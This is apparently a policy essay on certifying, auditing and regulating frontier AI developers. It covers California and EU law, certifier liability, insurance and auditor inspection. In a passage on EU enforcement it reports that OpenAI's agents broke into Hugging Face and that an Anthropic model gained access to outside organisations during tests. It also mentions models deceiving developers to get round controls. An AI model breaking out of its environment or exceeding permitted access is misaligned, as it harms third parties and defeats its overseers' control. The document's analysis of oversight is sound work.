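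The signed law, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. A designated organisation may charge the developer it assesses a market rate, but the fee must not depend on the result. A developer that dislikes the result can still hire a different organisation the next year. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do roughly this without the bill.

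*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the voluntary scheme as a way to lead on AI safety while Washington fails to act. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It objected that the state would designate verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed them, and would require no minimum experience from applicants. It preferred international standards and existing accreditation.

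Its most telling objection is that the law gives weight in court to audits under "identified" standards without explaining who identifies a standard or how. The Alliance also feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves, and wanted the law to bar courts from treating the lack of an audit as proof of negligence. That pressure would do little harm if the audits were good, but developers seeking legal protection would have reason to buy the cheapest audit a judge will accept, which may not be the most thorough. OpenAI belongs to the Alliance, yet it supported both this bill and the companion bill, AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

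AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The independence rules are weaker than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, though it keeps a general ban on interests that would impair their independence.

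California had already ruled out a different defence in 2025. Under *AB 316* (GovBuddy), a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable, and a good audit might support that argument.

### When the certifier has to pay

An injured person may also sue the certifier, especially if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman bought shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine and slipped in them on a vinyl floor. An appeal court let her sue the publisher for negligent misrepresentation because the seal implied that the publisher had taken reasonable steps to examine the product. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man, and a federal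 court let him sue Underwriters Laboratories for carelessly approving it. Neither court decided that the certifier had been careless.

The two cases would help different victims of AI. Hanberry had relied on the seal, whereas a stranger harmed in an AI-assisted cyber attack has probably never heard of the developer's certificate. The reasoning in *Hempstead* is broader, because it allows that someone who takes on a safety task for a client can owe care to the strangers the task should protect. A management-system certifier would argue that it never undertook to examine the model, and the wording of its certificate would support that argument.

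Standards bodies can also be liable. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an association that had resisted recommending a screening test for donated blood. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion, and the jury held the association 30% responsible.

A long legal fight over a certifier's liability followed the breast implant fraud at PIP. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the rules on notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a notified body must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the claim of Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient in that case. In 2020 it accepted in another patient's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

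In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 over PIP's silicone implants. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, but the Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the authorities banned the implants, appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found that TÜV had been negligent. PIP had collapsed in 2010, and its insurer, Allianz, had limited its cover to €10 million a year and to harm suffered in France. Paying just €3,000 to each of the roughly 30,000 Frenchwomen with the implants would have cost €90 million.

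Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful beyond protecting their reputation, but it can also drive them away. Suppose a certifier charges a frontier developer $500,000 and faces a one-in-1,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion. Its expected loss is $1 million, twice its fee, even before the cost of the audit. It would have to charge far more, limit its liability by contract, or write a certificate so narrow that nobody could rely on it. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but this helps victims only up to the policy limit.

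### How insurers price a certificate

An insurer loses money if it trusts a worthless certificate, so it has a better reason than most buyers to find out what a certificate predicts. Suppose that each year 1% of certified companies and 2% of uncertified ones claim $20 million for damage caused by their AI agents. The insurer expects to pay an average of $200,000 per certified customer and $400,000 per uncertified one. If it adds 30% for costs and profit, a certified customer saves $260,000 a year in premiums.

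The insurer first has to learn that certified companies are safer. With claims this rare, it would need to observe about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified customers for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A new AI insurer has far less data than that, so it has to rely on tests and judgement. It can also pass much of the risk to other insurers, which leaves it with less to lose if it issues a poor certificate.

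Insurers already offer several kinds of cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses the customer's model, and the policy covers the customer if the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. If a chatbot has always got 5% of its answers wrong, one more mistake alone would not trigger a payment. The voice-agent company ElevenLabs obtained cover through its AIUC-1 certificate in early 2026.

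Other insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The largest developers have trouble buying enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insured itself against new AI risks for up to $300 million, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

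### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of losing $10 million, it will usually pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $200 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one fault hits them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, but the insurer would need a huge reserve to survive that year. Certifying each customer would help little if every certifier had missed the same fault.

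In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion and that their insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. CrowdStrike's engineers fixed the update within hours, but an attacker using an AI model would keep attacking.

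AI developers have no shared pool for extreme losses comparable to the one for American nuclear reactors. A special law requires each reactor owner to buy about $500 million of private insurance and promise to contribute to the pool after a serious accident. Together the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability to that amount.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the potential harm exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Halving that chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but would save the developer's owners only $500 million, because they cannot lose more than the company. They would therefore reject a safeguard that cost $1 billion. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could restore the incentive if insurers charged riskier developers more,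 but no insurer has the claims history to set those prices or the capital to pay such a claim.

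## Audits and public oversight beyond certification

Where courts and insurers cannot give a developer enough reason to prevent harm, governments can supervise the developer directly or supervise the private auditors who examine it. The best evidence on whether supervising auditors works comes from financial auditing.

### Inspecting the auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges choose and pay their own auditors, much as most certificate holders choose and pay their certifiers. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and its auditor Andersen collapsed. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the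 staff. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory levy, so none of them can cut its budget by withdrawing.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared two groups of auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States: those the board could inspect, and those it could not because some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Auditors the board could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business, and they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also seemed to manipulate reported profits less. These differences were not present before inspections began. Lamoreaux grouped auditors by whether inspectors could visit, so the prospect of a visit seems to matter as well as the visit itself.

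*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines how audit firms respond when inspectors find fault with their work. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, so auditing them resembles auditing a management system. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in an audit firm's internal control audits, the firm went on to fail more clients' controls. It failed more clients whose accounts were wrong, which suggests that it was not just protecting itself. Its fees also rose.

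However, *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not appear to use the board's reports when choosing an auditor, and that the reports revealed less than the reviews by fellow accountants that they had replaced. By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within a year. Inspection may therefore improve audits without helping anyone tell good auditors from bad ones.

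Inspectors also still find a lot of poor work. Two decades after the board's creation, they judged that the auditor had signed without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so these figures overstate the problem, but they don't suggest that inspection has solved it. KPMG evaded inspection by hiring staff from the board, obtaining secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and altering its paperwork for past audits. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the resulting charges.

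The PCAOB checks each audit against detailed auditing standards. Auditors of frontier models have no such standards yet, so a public inspector could catch skipped work but would have little basis for judging whether an auditor had chosen the right test.

### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has had formal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it ask for access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

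A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. But developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the Commission will often be acting on one that people already use.

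When a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also settle the case by making that promise binding. This could turn a company's own safety policy into an enforceable duty, but only if the promise is specific enough to tell whether the company has broken it. Christoph warns that if the Commission accepted vague assurances, other developers would conclude that the Office is reluctant to confront them.

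A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June, puts some outside pressure on the Office. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. An alert does not oblige the Office to act either, because the European Commission's *Article 90* says only that it "may" use its powers. Still, if the Office ignored a formal warning from its own experts and an accident followed, it would have to justify that decision.

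Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient. A certifier could have withheld a certificate, but the Office could follow up with a legal demand.

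The Office may not be able to go much further in these cases. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Office can recall a model on sale but has little power over an internal prototype, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Commission seems to take a broader view of its powers, since its questions cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission's spokesman had already told developers in September to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls.

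### California's reports and the federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes their risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU may struggle to regulate such models.

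The developer still chooses its own limits, as it would under ISO/IEC 42001, but the law makes it illegal to break them, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a frontier developer. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 million penalty alone would justify spending no more than $500,000 on a safeguard. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

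Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

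SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU has opened its own tool for confidential reports (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). Such channels could matter more than their modest cost suggests, since a tip-off exposed the fraud at the implant maker PIP after 12 favourable audits.

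The idea behind California's law is to trust companies to manage the risks while the government collects evidence and checks their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a first step and say the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia is studying how to license the auditors.

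Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary federal scheme in which the government tests models' hacking abilities against a classified threshold. If a model exceeds the threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before they release it to selected partners. The National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert is in a position to catch the agency's mistakes.

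Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and allow the government to block a dangerous model, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

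| | Who may demand access | Who may stop a release | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office: documents, the model, source code | Commission, through restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Nobody, but developers must send reports | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EO 14409 | Federal government, if the developer agrees | Nobody | None |
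| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | New regulator, for evaluations | Federal government | Blocked model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | New regulator, for evaluations | Federal government, by refusing approval | No lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal government | Blocked model; liability to third parties |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way governments approve airliners. But tests can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is safe. If the regulator had to be sure of safety, it might never approve a frontier model. If it instead approved every model that had not failed a test, approval would depend on how thoroughly it had tested.

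### Deeper audits and better auditors

Miles Brundage, who runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors want each audit to state how much confidence it can support. They propose four AI assurance levels:

- **Level 1:** auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and depend heavily on what the company tells them.
- **Level 2:** auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word, and examine risks across the company.
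- **Level 3:** auditors have deep access over a long period and can rule out much more of what a company might hide.
- **Level 4:** verification is continuous and would work even if the company were trying hard to deceive the auditors.

The paper recommends level 1 audits as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two higher levels need methods that do not exist yet. At every level, the paper recommends that auditors consider the whole company, not only its released products.

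Such a scale would have helped readers of METR's two reviews of Anthropic, one based on a single internal report and the other on 11 weeks inside the company. But the level describes the audit, not the model. A company could advertise that it had "achieved level 2" even if the level 2 audit concluded that it was reckless.

Full access also does little to help an auditor who uses the wrong test, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement even about the main risks. The Center lists eight factors it thinks effective assessment requires, and warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The first version of California's SB 813, for example, would have given certified developers a nearly complete defence in court.

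The quality of the auditors is a separate problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the field fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three remedies: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The British government preferred to start with the professionals because the other two options depend on technical standards that are still immature.

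This order is sensible, but a qualified person can still work for a firm that needs to please its client. Accrediting firms would address independence more directly, as accreditation bodies already try to do for certifiers of management systems. Certifying processes would help least at present, because an auditor can follow an approved process and still miss a danger it does not cover. The roadmap counted 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent auditors were a small part of it. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026.

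### Weaknesses and remedies

Most weaknesses of certification have a plausible remedy, but the evidence for the remedies varies a lot. In the table, "tested elsewhere" means researchers have measured an effect in another industry. "Tried in AI" means only that somebody has started using the remedy.

| Weakness of certification | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | Random assignment and central payment | Tested elsewhere: pollution audits in Gujarat |
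| Nobody outside checks whether an audit was thorough | Public inspection of auditors | Tested elsewhere: American financial audits |
| A bad result costs the client little | A regulator that can punish or close | Tested elsewhere, indirectly: Gujarat's dirtiest plants faced the severest penalties and made the cuts |
| The client controls the evidence | A legal right to records and models | Tried in AI: the EU's requests for information |
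| Warnings do not reach the assessor | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Tried in AI: California and the EU |
| The audit misses internal models | Assessors inside the company | Tried in AI by invitation; only proposed as a legal duty |
| The certificate covers procedures, not the model | Government tests before release | Tried in AI: China's filing system, mainly for other hazards |
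| The developer sets its own limit on risk | A limit set by a public authority | Only proposed |
| Readers cannot tell a deep audit from a shallow one | Assurance levels | Only proposed |
| The auditor lacks the skills | Certification of individual auditors | Only proposed |

The three remedies with measured effects all change auditors' or clients' incentives, and a government could adopt them without any advance in AI research. The limit on risk would require better evaluations, because current ones are not reliable enough to show whether a model exceeds it.

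The remedies also depend on one another. An inspector of auditors needs a standard to inspect against, and a right to documents is of little use if nobody can act on what they contain. Adding one remedy to a voluntary certificate may therefore achieve much less than it has elsewhere.

### Objections

**There are too few experts.** The AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Suppose six developers each release two models a year, and each model needs a separate study for each of the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess. If each study takes about two person-years, as Apollo's did at OpenAI, the total is 96 person-years of work a year, about two and a half times what the whole safety team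 could do.

The Office could delegate some of this work by requiring developers to commission the studies. It would then inspect the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests, as the American audit board and the Gujarat researchers did. It could also concentrate on the few most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI recommends. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have specialists and secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. These measures would not quickly increase the number of experts, but they would use the existing ones where they are most needed.

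**Frontier developers could afford their share of the cost.** At $500,000 per person-year, the 96 person-years would cost $48 million a year, or $8 million for each of the six developers. By comparison, the PCAOB's budget was about $400 million in 2025. An exemption like SB 53's revenue threshold would spare small companies. Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. If a developer releases a model every six months, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of the time between releases. Starting the review during training would shorten the delay.

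**Auditors could leak secrets.** Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders who have seen their source code or know how to get round their safeguards. But secrecy is also the main argument for auditors, because when a company cannot safely publish its evidence, someone with access has to check it on the public's behalf. The EU's rules for evaluating models include protections for confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under voluntary access agreements, the developer usually decides what to redact. A regulator could decide instead, after hearing the developer's reasons, and could require the auditor to say whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

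**Industry may capture the overseers too.** KPMG's use of former PCAOB staff illustrates the risk, and the AI field is much smaller than accountancy. Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since moved: one author to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves do not prove bias, and they can bring expertise into government. But an assessor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

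The private evaluators' own rules may not prevent this. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that the standard cannot deal with evaluators' hope of being invited back. Financial need strengthens that hope, since many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press points out. Banning assessors from taking a job with a client for a year or two, and funding them through a compulsory levy, would help with both the conflicts over jobs and the financial dependence.

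Politicians can also apply pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said that the EU would pay "a very big price". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped that part. The best protection is probably to have one body write the standard, another inspect, and a third able to warn the public. The EU's scientific panel is a partial example. A company or a president would then have to influence several bodies to hide a problem, though decisions would also take longer.

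**State rules differ.** California allows 15 days for reporting most incidents, while New York allows 72 hours. Illinois requires yearly audits, and California does not. A developer can often comply by following the strictest rule everywhere, at least where the states define an incident in the same way, but not if two states require different auditors or methods. A single federal law would be simpler, and developers would have good reason to want one, but it could replace strict state rules with weak national ones. The three proposals in Congress avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place, so they would set a minimum without removing the differences between states. States could remove many of these differences by accepting one another's audits, provided that each audit covers what the other state's law requires.
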